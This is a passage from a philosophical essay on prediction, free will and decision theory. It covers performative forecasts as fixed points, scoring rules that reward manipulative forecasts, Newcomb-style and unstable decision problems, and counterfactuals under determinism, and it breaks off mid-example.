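Velleman claims only to explain why we feel free, not to show that we are. Fernandes argues that his theory doesn't explain the feeling either. In one example, Tamsin's partner tells her that she will go to bed. She believes him because she trusts him, and the belief gives her the extra motive she needs to go. If he had told her that she would have a bath, that prediction would have worked equally well. Tamsin is epistemically free to believe either prediction, but forming a belief because someone told her something doesn't feel like making a free choice. Velleman could perhaps answer that she is still free to contradict her partner, and that she would be right if she did.

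Fernandes's other example is harder to answer. Raamy is so stubborn that if he believed he was going to swim into a certain river, he would do it. But the river is full of crocodiles, and he is too afraid of them to form the belief. He knows both of these things about himself, and he doesn't feel free to swim. So to feel free, people must also feel *able* to form the different beliefs. But saying that Tamsin feels able to believe whatever she likes about her own decisions is more or less saying that she feels free to decide, so epistemic freedom adds nothing.

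Fernandes's own explanation, which is close to Kapitan's, relies on ignorance. In *A Deliberative Account of Causation* (2016), she says that we take ourselves to be free because our beliefs don't settle what we will decide, while our decision will settle what we do.

Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, doubts that we need to be ignorant of what we will choose while we are still deciding. Suppose you are thinking about adopting a child, a complicated decision you haven't made yet. Your best friend, who knows you well, is sure you will adopt, and you trust her, so you are sure too. You still have to work through your reasons. As you begin to see how strong they are, you don't have to set her prediction aside, and if anything you become more confident that she was right.

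Hieronymi explains this by distinguishing being certain of an outcome from thinking that your decision won't affect it. Someone with a genetic condition may have a 30% chance of developing an illness, whatever he does. The outcome is uncertain, but it would be pointless to try to decide it. In the adoption case, you are certain of the outcome, but only because you are certain that you will decide on it. If Hieronymi is right, we can feel free about an act that we know we will do, provided that we think it depends on our decision. That fits the case of Jack and his bus fare better than an account based on ignorance does.

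### Accurate forecasts as fixed points

Your friend knew that you would adopt the child whether or not she told you so. But to make an accurate forecast, Tamsin's partner had to work out what she would do after hearing it, because she would have stayed up if he had kept quiet.

Let x be the probability of an act that a forecaster announces, and let f(x) be the probability that the agent does the act after hearing the announcement. The forecast is accurate if

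f(x) = x

A value of x that satisfies this is a *fixed point*, a prediction that remains correct after the agent has reacted to it. If the agent pays no attention to forecasts, f(x) is the same number whatever x is, and the forecaster only has to announce that number. The other possibilities are more interesting. Consider three agents:

- **The influenced agent** has f(x) = 0.2 + 0.6x.
- **The suggestible agent** does the act if the forecast is at least 0.5, and otherwise doesn't.
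- **The contrarian** does the act if the forecast is below 0.5, and otherwise doesn't.

| Forecast announced | Influenced agent | Suggestible agent | Contrarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.38 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |

For the influenced agent, x = 0.2 + 0.6x gives 0.4x = 0.2, so the only accurate forecast is 0.5. A forecaster could find it by trial and error. If he announces 0.9, the true probability is 0.74. If he then announces 0.74, the probability becomes 0.644, and each further correction brings him closer to 0.5.

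The suggestible agent has two fixed points, 0 and 1. She is like Tamsin in the first table, who would be right whether she predicted that she would go to bed or that she would stay up. An agent has epistemic freedom when more than one confident prediction of her act is a fixed point.

No announced forecast of a contrarian's choice can be right. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) describes such a person, Bob, who enjoys doing the opposite of what he or others predict. He isn't reasoning badly, because he really does get more pleasure from an act that nobody expected. A forecaster could still predict him easily by keeping the forecast private, since someone who has just announced a 0.9 probability that Bob will do something knows that he won't.

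Governments can behave like the contrarian. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) imagine a forecast of Covid-19 cases. If the forecast says that a surge is more likely than not, the government imposes social distancing and the surge doesn't happen. Otherwise the government does nothing and the surge happens, so the forecast is wrong either way.

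A fixed point must exist if f is *continuous*, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast never makes a large difference to the probability of the act. The gap f(x) − x is at least 0 when x = 0, because f(0) can't be below 0, and at most 0 when x = 1, because f(1) can't be above 1. Since f has no jumps, the gap has none either, so it must be zero for some x from 0 to 1. Brouwer's fixed point theorem extends this result to forecasts with more than two outcomes.

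In 1954, Herbert Simon applied this reasoning to public predictions, as did Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani in a separate paper. Simon considered election forecasts, which might lead some voters to join the winning side and others to support the underdog. Continuity is a reasonable assumption there, since moving a forecast from 50% to 51% will change few people's votes. It is less reasonable for a single agent with a fixed rule. No forecast is accurate for the contrarian because his probability of acting jumps from 1 to 0 at a forecast of 0.5. If it fell gradually as the forecast rose, so that f(x) = 1 − x, a forecast of 0.5 would be accurate.

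### Choosing which true forecast to announce

Continuity guarantees at least one accurate forecast, but there may be several. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper that publishes the probability of a run on a certain bank. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, so a gloomier forecast makes a run more likely. Their formula is

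f(x) = x − 1.5(x − 0.1)(x − 0.6)(x − 0.9)

which has fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. If the newspaper publishes 10%, the probability of a run is 10%, and if it publishes 90%, the probability is 90%. Both forecasts are perfectly accurate, but one of them puts the bank in much more danger.

If the newspaper keeps correcting its forecast to match what readers are doing, it will reach one of these values, and its first forecast determines which one. A forecast of 0.3 makes the true probability about 0.25, and further corrections lead down to 0.1. A forecast of 0.7 makes it about 0.72, and further corrections lead up to 0.9.

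So a forecaster with some other motive can steer people without saying anything false. An editor who had bet against the bank would publish 90%. If Tamsin's partner wants the light off, he can tell her that she is going to bed. Nobody could catch either of them by checking their forecasts against what happened, because the forecasts would be right. Oesterheld and colleagues say that ideally a forecaster wouldn't think about how to influence the world, and that otherwise it should choose good fixed points over bad ones. However, a forecaster can't work out which ones are good from accuracy alone.

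If changing the forecast always moves the true probability by at most some fixed fraction of the change, and that fraction is below 1, there is exactly one fixed point. For the influenced agent the fraction is 0.6. Forecasters can steer people by choosing among true predictions only if, over some part of the range, the true probability moves at least as much as the forecast does.

### Paying forecasters for accuracy

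A forecaster might not announce a fixed point, depending on how we reward him. The usual method is a *proper scoring rule*, which gives him the highest expected score if he reports his honest probability. Under the squared-error rule, a common example, he announces a probability x, and his penalty is (1 − x)² if the act happens and x² if it doesn't. When the act has a fixed probability of 0.7, his expected penalty is lowest if he announces 0.7.

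These rules assume that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. If it does, the expected penalty is

f(x)(1 − x)² + (1 − f(x))x² = (x − f(x))² + f(x)(1 − f(x))

The first term on the right measures how inaccurate the forecast is. The second measures how uncertain the outcome is, and the forecaster can reduce it by making the outcome more predictable. For the influenced agent, the results are:

| Forecast | Probability of the act | Inaccuracy | Uncertainty | Expected penalty |
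|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The only accurate forecast has the *highest* expected penalty. He does best to announce that the act is certain or impossible, though either forecast is somewhat wrong. The bank case is more worrying. The newspaper's average penalty is 0.09 if it announces a 0.1 or 0.9 probability of a run, but only 0.054 if it announces that a run is certain, because that announcement makes a run 94.6% likely.

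Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this problem is general. A scoring rule is strictly proper if only the honest forecast scores best when forecasts don't influence the outcome. For any such rule, there are cases with a single fixed point where some other forecast scores better than the fixed point. If we draw f at random from a suitably smooth range of possibilities, then with probability 1 no forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is both accurate and best-scoring.

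They also give an upper limit on the error, which grows with the greatest rate at which the forecast changes the true probability. For two outcomes and the squared-error rule, the limit is half that rate. For the influenced agent, this gives 0.3, and the actual error was 0.2. If the forecaster's influence is bounded, scoring rules can be designed to make the error as small as we like when there are two outcomes, but not when there are more. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that proper scoring rules can reward forecasters for manipulating yes-or-no outcomes, and constructed a simple class of rules that don't.

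Another approach changes the forecaster's goal. Perdomo and colleagues (2020) call forecasts that affect their outcomes *performative predictions* and distinguish two kinds of success. A prediction is *performatively optimal* if no other prediction would score better, given how each would affect the outcome. It is *performatively stable* if it scores best against the outcomes it produced, so the forecaster sees no reason to revise it. For the influenced agent under the squared-error rule, 0 and 1 are optimal and 0.5 is stable. Oesterheld and colleagues show that stable forecasts are fixed points. A forecaster reaches one for the influenced agent if he keeps adjusting to past results and ignores his own influence, as the one who moved from 0.9 to 0.74 did. Oesterheld and colleagues show that prediction markets also lead to forecasts at or near fixed points. That makes the forecasts honest,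 but with the suggestible agent the forecaster could still end up at either 0 or 1.

### Forecasting what would follow from each act

The problem with the Covid-19 prediction was that it didn't specify what the government would do. Boeken and colleagues propose a *conditional* forecast, which in this case would be many cases without distancing and few with it. Both halves remain correct after the government reads the published forecast and imposes distancing.

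This works if the forecast affects the number of cases only through the government's action, and nothing else influences both. Boeken and colleagues prove that, when we know which things affect which but not how strongly, a correct forecast is guaranteed if and only if this kind of separation holds. It would not hold if people were frightened by the forecast in the newspaper and stayed at home whatever the government did. So Tamsin's partner could tell her how tired she would be tomorrow if she went to bed now and how tired she would be if she stayed up, and leave the choice to her.

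Scoring is still a problem, because only the forecast for the chosen option is tested. Suppose drug A cures 60% of patients and drug B cures 10%, and a doctor gives whichever drug has the better forecast. If the forecaster honestly reports 0.6 for A and 0.1 for B, the doctor gives A, and the expected squared-error penalty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the forecaster lies and reports 0.05 for A, but still reports 0.1 for B, the doctor gives B, and the expected penalty falls to 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The lie goes undetected because no patient takes A.

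Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules can't in general prevent this. One of their solutions is to pay the forecaster partly according to how well things turn out for the decision-maker, so that both want the patient to get drug A. The other is to score the forecaster on an unbiased estimate of the difference between his forecast and the true probabilities that result from it.

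### Predicting the rule instead of the act

A conditional forecast avoids predicting the agent's choice. Sometimes the choice is exactly what a forecaster has to predict, as in Newcomb's problem. In a variant of that problem, both boxes are transparent, so the agent can see whether the million is there before she chooses. Suppose the predictor puts it there if and only if he predicts that she will take one box. A contrarian can then follow the rule "take one box if and only if the million is missing":

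| Prediction | What the contrarian sees | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| She will take one box | The million | Takes both boxes |
| She will take both boxes | No million | Takes one box |

The predictor is wrong in both cases, which contradicts the assumption that he is nearly always right. Christopher Meacham dealt with this by stipulating that agents don't follow such rules. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) instead changes what the predictor predicts. The predictor fills the box if and only if he predicts that she would take one box *on seeing that it was full*. The contrarian would take both, so he leaves it empty. She then takes the empty box alone and gets nothing. This doesn't prove him wrong, because he made no prediction about what she would do if she saw that it was empty.

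In a *causal graph*, arrows run from causes to their direct effects, and no chain of arrows may lead back to where it started. If the prediction depends on the agent's act, and the act depends on the prediction she sees, the arrows form a loop. A *mechanised* causal graph adds an item for each variable that fixes how the variable responds to its causes. For a decision, this item is the agent's *decision rule*, which determines what she does for each thing she might see. The prediction can then depend on the rule, and the act on both the rule and the prediction, without a loop.

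The same remedy applies to the three agents. The forecaster can't announce an accurate probability for the contrarian's act, but he can correctly describe the contrarian's rule as "does the act if and only if the forecast is below 0.5". Describing the suggestible agent's rule also shows that her act depends on which forecast she hears, so whoever chooses the forecast also chooses the act. The prediction "She will go to bed" is true but doesn't show this.

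A forecaster who publishes the contrarian's rule can still be wrong, because a complete description of the rule would have to include what the contrarian does on hearing that description. If he can find that line, he will do the opposite, which makes the description false. The predictor with the transparent boxes avoids this problem because the contrarian can learn from an empty box only what he would have done with a full one. To predict a contrarian completely, a forecaster has to keep at least part of the prediction from him.

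## When the expected choice changes which option looks best

Even if a predictor hides his prediction from an agent, she can try to guess it. If he is reliable, her best clue is what she expects herself to do. In Newcomb's problem, a change in that expectation doesn't affect how causal decision theory ranks the options, but in other problems it raises one option's score and lowers the other's.

Suppose there are two options, A and B, and K is a hypothesis about something the agent can't influence, such as what the predictor wrote down. If her choice is evidence about K, then her credence in K is

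P(K) = P(A) × P(K | A) + P(B) × P(K | B)

and so it depends on her act credences, P(A) and P(B). Causal decision theorists use P(K) to weight the outcomes. If A does well when K is true and B does well when K is false, then which of them looks better may depend on which one she expects to take.

In *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions*, Hare and Hedden (2015) use the name *Decision Dependence* for the claim that what you ought to do at a certain time sometimes depends on what you believe you will do at that time. This "ought" is subjective, or relative to your beliefs. In this sense, a hungry guest ought to eat the delicious-looking hors d'oeuvres even if, unknown to the guest, they contain botulism. A decision is self-frustrating if expecting to take an option makes it look worse, and self-reinforcing if expecting to take it makes it look better.

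### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper illustrated the self-frustrating kind with an old story. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says he is coming for the man tomorrow. The terrified man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day. Death explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because he knew their appointment was in Aleppo.

Now suppose the man knows how Death works. Death draws up an appointment book weeks ahead, using reliable predictions, and the man will die if and only if the book names the city he is in. To put numbers on this, let the book be right 90% of the time whichever city he chooses, and let survival be worth 100 and death 0. If *a* is his credence that he will go to Aleppo, his credence that the book says Aleppo is 0.1 + 0.8a, and the causal scores are

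going to Aleppo: 100 × (0.9 − 0.8a) = 90 − 80a

staying in Damascus: 100 × (0.1 + 0.8a) = 10 + 80a

If he is sure he will stay, Aleppo looks better by 90 to 10, and if he is sure he will go, Damascus looks better by the same margin. The scores are equal only when a is 1/2.

*Death in Damascus*, on the explanatory website Arbital, supposes that the man starts with a 0.01% credence that he will suddenly travel to Aleppo. He is then almost certain that Damascus is the fatal city, so he flees. But that calculation relies on a credence he could hardly keep while preparing to leave.

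This case is easier for evidential decision theorists, because the man's chance of surviving is 10% given either choice. Both options therefore score 10, and he can choose whichever place is more comfortable.

### The psychopath button

The Damascus case is symmetrical, so perhaps it doesn't matter much what the man does. Schwarz describes an asymmetrical case that Andy Egan published in 2007. In it, you can press a button that will kill all psychopaths. You would like that, unless you are one yourself. You are confident that you aren't, but you also think that only a psychopath would press the button.

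Say that pressing is worth 10 if you aren't a psychopath and −90 if you are, and that not pressing is worth 0. Let *p* be your credence that you will press, and let your credence that you are a psychopath be 0.95 if you press and 0.05 if you don't. Overall, it is 0.05 + 0.9p, so the causal score of pressing is

10 − 100 × (0.05 + 0.9p) = 5 − 90p

| Credence that you will press | Credence that you are a psychopath | Score for pressing | Score for not pressing |
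|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.068 | 3.2 | 0 |
| 1/18 (about 0.056) | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | −40 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.95 | −85 | 0 |

Someone who thinks she almost certainly won't press therefore gives pressing the higher score. Egan objected that causal decision theory then recommends an act that she should expect to kill her. *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* (2019), a defence of the theory, calls this case the most prominent of those that have led philosophers to modify or reject it. The evidential scores are −85 for pressing and 0 for not pressing, so they favour not pressing, which is what most people would say she should do.

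### A choice that confirms itself

Here is a self-reinforcing case. A predictor who is right 90% of the time has put $100 in box A if he predicted you would take A, or $60 in box B if he predicted you would take B. The other box is empty. You may take one box.

Let p now be your credence that you will take A. Your credence that he predicted A is q = 0.1 + 0.8p, so A scores 100q and B scores 60(1 − q):

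| Credence that you will take A | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 | $54 |
| 0.3 | $34 | $39.60 |
| 0.344 | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| 0.4 | $42 | $34.80 |
| 1 | $90 | $6 |

B looks better if your probability of taking A is below about 0.344. If that makes you more confident that you will take B, you will also become more confident that the money is in B, and B will look better still. Once you are sure of taking B, you expect $54. Someone who started slightly above 0.344 could become sure of taking A in the same way, and would then expect $90. Both expectations are correct, like the newspaper's rival forecasts about the bank.

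### Jeffrey's test

Richard Jeffrey proposed a test for whether a choice can survive your learning that you have made it. He hoped that it would bring evidential decision theory into line with causal decision theory on Newcomb's problem. In the causal version of the test, an option is *ratifiable* if, on the supposition that you have finally decided on it, no alternative has a higher causal score. The test gives these results:

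| You have decided to | Score of that option | Score of the alternative | Ratifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box (Newcomb) | $990,000 | $991,000 | No |
| Take both boxes (Newcomb) | $11,000 | $10,000 | Yes |
| Press the button | −85 | 0 | No |
| Not press the button | 0 | 5 | No |
| Take box A | $90 | $6 | Yes |
| Take box B | $54 | $10 | Yes |

So the test selects one option in Newcomb's problem, but it rejects both options with the button and accepts both with the boxes.

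Adding a random device can create a ratifiable option where there was none. The man in Damascus could toss a coin, and you could use a machine that presses the button with probability 1/18. If deciding to use the machine left you 10% confident that you were a psychopath, every option would score 0, and you would have no reason to change your mind. However, Paul Weirich described a version of the Damascus story in which Death finds anyone who randomises. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, also warns against "solving" a problem by adding options to it.

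Even when ratifiable options exist, it would be a mistake to insist on choosing one. Joyce (2011), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, discusses an example from Anil Gupta in which someone can smoke a cigar, smoke a cigarette or smoke nothing. People inclined to choose either cigars or cigarettes would be slightly better off with the other, and much worse off smoking nothing. People inclined not to smoke would be slightly worse off if they did. Only not smoking is ratifiable. But not smoking would almost certainly be terrible for someone with a strong urge to smoke, and it would be crazy for her to choose it just because it is ratifiable.

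### Deliberation as repeated revision

An agent doesn't have to act on her first set of scores. In *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990), Brian Skyrms modelled deliberation as a loop with two steps:

1. The agent scores her options using her current credences.
2. She raises her credence that she will take any option that scores above the average for her options, weighted by her act credences, and lowers it for any option that scores below. She also adjusts her credences about the predictor, or whatever else her choice is evidence about.

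She then scores the options again with the new credences. When the credences and scores stop changing, she has reached *equilibrium*. Anyone who accepts the strong form of the exclusion thesis will object to the whole procedure, because she changes her act credences while deliberating.

One rule for the second step multiplies each act credence by the option's score divided by the average score, with the worst outcome set at 0. With the two boxes, if you start 0.4 confident that you will take A, the average is 0.4 × 42 + 0.6 × 34.80 = 37.68, so your new credence is

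0.4 × 42 / 37.68 = 0.446

If you repeat this, it rises to 0.53, 0.67, 0.86 and 0.97, and approaches 1. If you start at 0.3 instead, it falls to 0.27, 0.22, 0.15 and 0.08, and approaches 0.

With the button, we have to add 90 to every utility so that the worst is 0. If your credence that you will press starts at 1/2, pressing scores 50 and not pressing scores 90, so your credence drops to 0.36, then to 0.28, and eventually settles at 1/18. If it starts at 0.02, it rises slowly to the same value. The man in Damascus settles at 1/2. He would swing between the cities forever if he became certain of going to whichever one currently looked better, but as Armendt explains, smaller and smaller adjustments bring him to equilibrium.

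This rule can't raise an option's credence from zero, because it works by multiplication. If you begin certain that you won't press the button, you will stay certain, even though you score pressing 5 points higher. Joyce requires only that a rule not suddenly cut a below-average option's credence to zero, which would remove the option from consideration. That requirement doesn't help an option whose credence starts at zero.

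### Does this answer Egan?

Joyce thinks you should reconsider your first scores once you see which option they favour. He compares acting on them straight away to playing a hand of blackjack without looking at your own face-down card. You can calculate that you have a 0.4 chance of holding 17 or more, and that on those odds you should ask for another card. But it would be foolish to act on that calculation when you lose nothing by looking at the card first. Similarly, once you notice that pressing the button scores highest, you already know that you now favour pressing it. That is a sign that you are a psychopath, and you should take it into account before you act.

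If your preference for pressing were no evidence about whether you were a psychopath, your credence that you were one would stay at 0.05, and pressing would still score 5. On Joyce's view, you should then press, just as you should take any other gamble with those odds. The case threatens causal decision theory only if your preferences are evidence, and in that case the theory doesn't recommend pressing straight away.

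Armendt gives a simpler reply. Given the beliefs you start with, causal decision theory endorses pressing. Once you favour pressing and have concluded that you are probably a psychopath, it endorses *not* pressing. Egan criticises the first endorsement using beliefs you acquire only later. Armendt suspects that the intuition against pressing comes from taking this one step of deliberation and then stopping. *On an alleged counter-example to causal decision theory* similarly argues that Egan judges the act using a description of the situation that is inconsistent with the one used to calculate its score.

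These replies are convincing about the first calculation, but they still have to tell you what to do in the end.

### A stable credence that names no act

Deliberation about the button ends with a credence of 1/18 that you will press it, but you must still either press it or not. Joyce answers that both options now score 0, so you may choose either, as you could with two identical bills. He calls this *picking*, and suggests tossing a coin if you can't pick without one.

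Many people find it absurd to call pressing permissible, since you know you will regret it. In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) argues that a rational person shouldn't be able to foresee that she will regret her decisions. He and Joyce both want agents to deliberate until they reach equilibrium, but Arntzenius thinks causal decision theory needs an extra principle to require this, while Joyce thinks the theory, properly understood, already requires it.

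Joyce also denies that foreseen regret always matters. If an expert warns you that you will regret eating a very hot pepper, you learn that the pepper is hot, and eating it immediately looks worse to you. At equilibrium, though, you have already taken account of everything you know. If you are a psychopath, which you think is 10% likely, you would be right to regret pressing, because it would leave you 90 worse off than not pressing. If you aren't, which you think is 90% likely, you would be right to regret not pressing, because it would leave you 10 worse off than pressing. The expected loss is 9 either way.

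Whether this is acceptable depends partly on how you pick. If you press because a coin landed heads, that is no further sign that you are a psychopath, and your chance of dying is about 10%. But if you "just press", that may still be a sign, and 95% of people who do this may die. Joyce thinks pressing is permissible either way, because your choice doesn't affect whether you are a psychopath. He gives the same answer even when the correlation is almost perfect.

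Joyce also distrusts the intuition. His main example is another of Egan's cases, in which you have a gun aimed at a despot. Killing him is worth 10, missing is worth −30, and not shooting is worth 0. A brain lesion makes people more likely to shoot and certain to miss. Most people say that you shouldn't shoot. Joyce then supposes that the despot is about to murder ten innocent people, and subtracts 10 from each utility, so that killing him is worth 0, missing −40 and doing nothing −10. The differences between the outcomes are unchanged, yet Joyce says that some people are now uncomfortable about doing nothing. He infers that the original intuition may come partly from a bias towards the status quo.

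This is suggestive, but Joyce reports no experiment, and in his version a third of the people who shoot don't have the lesion. Only one in twenty people who press the button survive, so a bias towards the status quo seems a less likely explanation for not wanting to press it.

The Damascus case raises a similar worry about money. At equilibrium, the man thinks he has a 1/2 chance of surviving in either city. Suppose a merchant offers him a ticket for $40 that pays his family $100 if he survives. By the causal calculation, the ticket is worth $50, so he should buy it. But nine out of ten buyers will lose their $40, and the average loss across all buyers is $30. A causal decision theorist can reply, as with Newcomb's problem, that the buyer doesn't cause his own bad luck. Ahmed (2010) argues in *Smokers and psychos* that Egan's cases add nothing to the argument against causal decision theory,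 and that if Newcomb's problem doesn't refute it, they don't either. That seems right about the ticket, since the dispute is again about whether to decide by how buyers have fared or by what one's choice can change.

### Where the deliberation starts

With the two boxes, unlike in Newcomb's problem, deliberation has two possible endings, and your starting credence determines which one you reach. Joyce's principle of using all the free information doesn't help you choose between them, because at either ending you have nothing left to learn from your scores.

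Sometimes it is reasonable for the starting credence to matter. If you have taken B in most earlier rounds, the predictor has probably noticed, and the money probably is in B. Without such a record, you might give A and B a credence of 1/2 each, which leads to A. But if you count taking B with your left hand and taking B with your right hand as separate options, as with the two bills, equal credences give A only 1/3. That is just below the threshold of 0.344, so deliberation leads to B, and you expect to end up with $54 instead of $90.

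Evidential decision theorists avoid this because they score A at $90 and B at $54 whatever the agent expects to do, as long as neither option has a credence of zero. Someone who has settled on B would gain nothing by switching, since her credence that A contains the money is now only 0.1. A causal decision theorist may point this out, but it is only a reason to stay with B once she has settled on it, and doesn't justify the starting credence that led her there.

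### Changing the theory or the options

Several philosophers have tried to get a definite answer without adopting evidential decision theory. Gallow starts from the causal theorist's complaint that evidential theorists "manage the news", meaning that they favour acts that are good signs over acts that do good. The usual causal remedy is to ignore everything that an act would tell you about the world. Gallow proposes to ignore news about how good the world already is, but to count news about how much good the act itself would do. With two options, we suppose that you take each in turn and ask how much better it does than the other:

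| Choice | Advantage of the first option, if you take it | Advantage of the second option, if you take it | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press or don't press | −85 | −5 | Don't press |
| Box A or box B | $84 | $44 | Box A |
| One box or two (Newcomb) | −$1,000 | $1,000 | Two boxes |

You would regret either pressing the button or not pressing it, but you would regret pressing it much more. These verdicts are attractive, and none of them depends on a starting credence. Comparing options in pairs becomes harder when there are more than two. Suppose choosing A wins a prize if a perfect predictor predicted B, choosing B wins if he predicted C, and choosing C wins if he predicted A. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so we need a further rule for choosing among the three.

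Solomon's *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* takes another approach, based on attitudes to risk. Pressing is a gamble with a terrible worst case, while not pressing is safe. Suppose you dislike such gambles so much that you would press only if your chance of being a psychopath were below 4%. Even when you are certain that you won't press, that chance is 5%, so you still prefer not to press and your decision is stable. This doesn't help the man in Damascus, who has no safe option. Solomon grants that risk-aversion can't be a complete solution, and describes the right causal response to pure instability as an open problem.

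A third possibility is that Egan has misdescribed the options. Bales (2020), in *Intentions and instability*, argues that Egan's objection fails if we choose between intentions, not acts such as pressing a button. Schwarz's robot, which selects a command without being sure what will follow, is a model of an agent that chooses between intentions.

An older idea, the *tickle defence*, is that an agent who knows her own mind well enough will stop treating her act as a sign of anything. If psychopaths press buttons because of a certain urge, you can check whether you feel the urge, and after that you learn nothing more from the pressing. The evidential and causal scores would then agree. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger argues that suitable models of deliberation can make this work for Newcomb's problem. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, extended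 Huttegger's framework to unstable problems and found that, on a plausible account of what the agent notices about herself, it gives no resolute answer. So even if self-knowledge settles the dispute between the two theories, the man at the crossroads may still be undecided.

The predictor in these cases can be the laws of nature rather than a person or a demon. In a deterministic world, an agent who knows enough about the past can treat a hypothesis about the laws as a perfectly reliable prediction of her choice. Arif Ahmed and Adam Elga use cases with deterministic laws to challenge causal decision theory. Fusco replies in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* by treating the laws as predictors and applying decision dependence to them.

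## What to hold fixed when imagining a different choice

Suppose the world is deterministic and you took a ten-dollar bill instead of a five. The laws of nature and the state of the universe long ago guaranteed that you would, so any possible world in which you took the five has either a different past or an event that breaks one of our laws. You probably imagine neither when you think "if I had taken the five, I would have five dollars". In causal decision theory, you hold fixed whatever your choice doesn't influence. That seems to include both the distant past and the laws, but you can't hold both fixed while imagining that you took the five.

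### A broken law or a different past

What we hold fixed often depends on why we are asking. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, borrows an example from Frank Jackson in which you stand on top of a building with no safety net below. A bystander says that if you jumped, you would die. You reply that you have no wish to die, so if you jumped, there would be a net. Neither claim seems false. The bystander holds fixed the missing net, while you hold fixed your state of mind. Gallow calls the bystander's kind of claim a *causal counterfactual*, which holds fixed whatever the imagined act doesn't influence. Decision theory needs this kind, because an agent who relied on the other might conclude that jumping is safe.

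Determinism makes trouble even for causal counterfactuals, because three natural claims turn out to conflict:

1. If you had taken the five, nothing would have broken a law of nature.
2. If you had taken the five, the universe would still have begun in the same way.
3. If you had taken the five, something would have been different.

In a deterministic world, the same beginning and unbroken laws guarantee that everything happens exactly as it did. So if the first two claims are true, you would have taken the ten even if you had taken the five, and nothing would have been different. This argument assumes that if two things would each have been true, anything they together guarantee would also have been true.

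Giving up the third claim has the worst consequence, because causal decision theory would then give all your options the same score. David Lewis gave up the first in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979). On his view, if you had taken the five, the past would have been the same until shortly before your choice. Then a small *miracle*, meaning an event that breaks the laws of our world, would have occurred, perhaps a few extra neurons firing in your brain. Gallow finds this hard to accept, because it means that if you had decided not to read his paper, our best physics would have been false.

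Lewis's *Are We Free to Break the Laws?* (1981), a reply to the consequence argument, distinguishes two abilities. One is the ability to break a law of nature, by doing something that is itself a violation or causes one, such as throwing a stone faster than light. The other is the ability to do something such that, if you did it, some event would have broken a law. Lewis claimed only that we have the second, though his view may seem to give us the first as well. Suppose you left a five-dollar bill where it was but could have picked it up. Picking it up breaks no law, and the law-breaking event would have happened before you reached for the bill, so you wouldn't have caused it.

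In *Against Counterfactual Miracles* (2016), Cian Dorr gives up the second claim. He thinks that if you had taken the five, the laws would still have held, but the past would have been slightly different all the way back to the beginning of the universe. The differences could be microscopic. Even so, this view makes the beginning of the universe depend, in a sense, on which bill you pick up.

### Betting on the past

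Arif Ahmed turned these views into a problem for causal decision theory by asking what an agent should bet on. In Gallow's adaptation of one of Ahmed's cases, you are certain that the laws are deterministic and that the universe began in a particular state, c. You must take one of two bets:

| | The universe began in state c | It began in some other state |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | $10 | $0 |
| Bet B | $1 | $11 |

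You should obviously take bet A, since you are certain that it pays $10 and that bet B pays $1. But suppose Dorr is right about the past. If you take A, you get $10, and if you had taken B, the universe would have begun differently and you would have got $11. If you take B, you get $1, and if you had taken A, you would have got nothing. Let p be your credence that you will take A. The causal scores are then

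bet A: p × 10 + (1 − p) × 0 = 10p

bet B: p × 11 + (1 − p) × 1 = 10p + 1

So causal decision theory recommends B whatever you expect to do. Charging you $5 to take part turns this into a sure loss. The fee lowers both scores equally, so the theory still recommends B, although you are certain that B will leave you $4 poorer and that A would leave you $5 richer.

Lewis's view avoids this result because the universe would have begun the same way even if you had chosen differently. But it fails in a companion case, where you bet on whether anything ever breaks a law. You are certain that nothing does. On Lewis's view, a miracle would have occurred if you had chosen differently, so the scores are the same as before and the theory again recommends B.

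In one of several replies on behalf of causal decision theory, James Joyce has suggested that these aren't genuine decisions. A possible argument for this is that someone who knew exactly how the universe began could in principle calculate which bet she would take. But she might know that it began in state c without being able to do the calculation. And if options are equally available, both bets would remain options even after a successful calculation.

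Dorr thinks situations like these are too outlandish for us to trust our judgements about them. He also notes that the problem arises only if the bet describes the initial state in a way that could have been false, such as a list of particle positions. If you bet that the universe began *the way it actually began*, bet A pays $10 and bet B pays $1 however it began, so causal decision theory recommends A. Alexander Sandgren and Timothy Luke Williamson have instead proposed modifying causal decision theory, and Boris Kment has proposed a different modification.

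### Keeping both the laws and the past

Gallow accepts all three claims about the five-dollar bill and rejects the assumption that makes them conflict. He bases counterfactuals on *causal models*. A model has variables, such as whether you bet and how a coin lands, and equations that describe how some of them influence others. To find out what would have happened, we change one variable, hold fixed every variable it doesn't influence, and recalculate the rest.

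In a simple example, you turn down a $1 bet on heads and the coin then lands heads. Let B be 1 if you bet and 0 if you don't, and let H be 1 for heads and −1 for tails. Your winnings in dollars are

W = B × H

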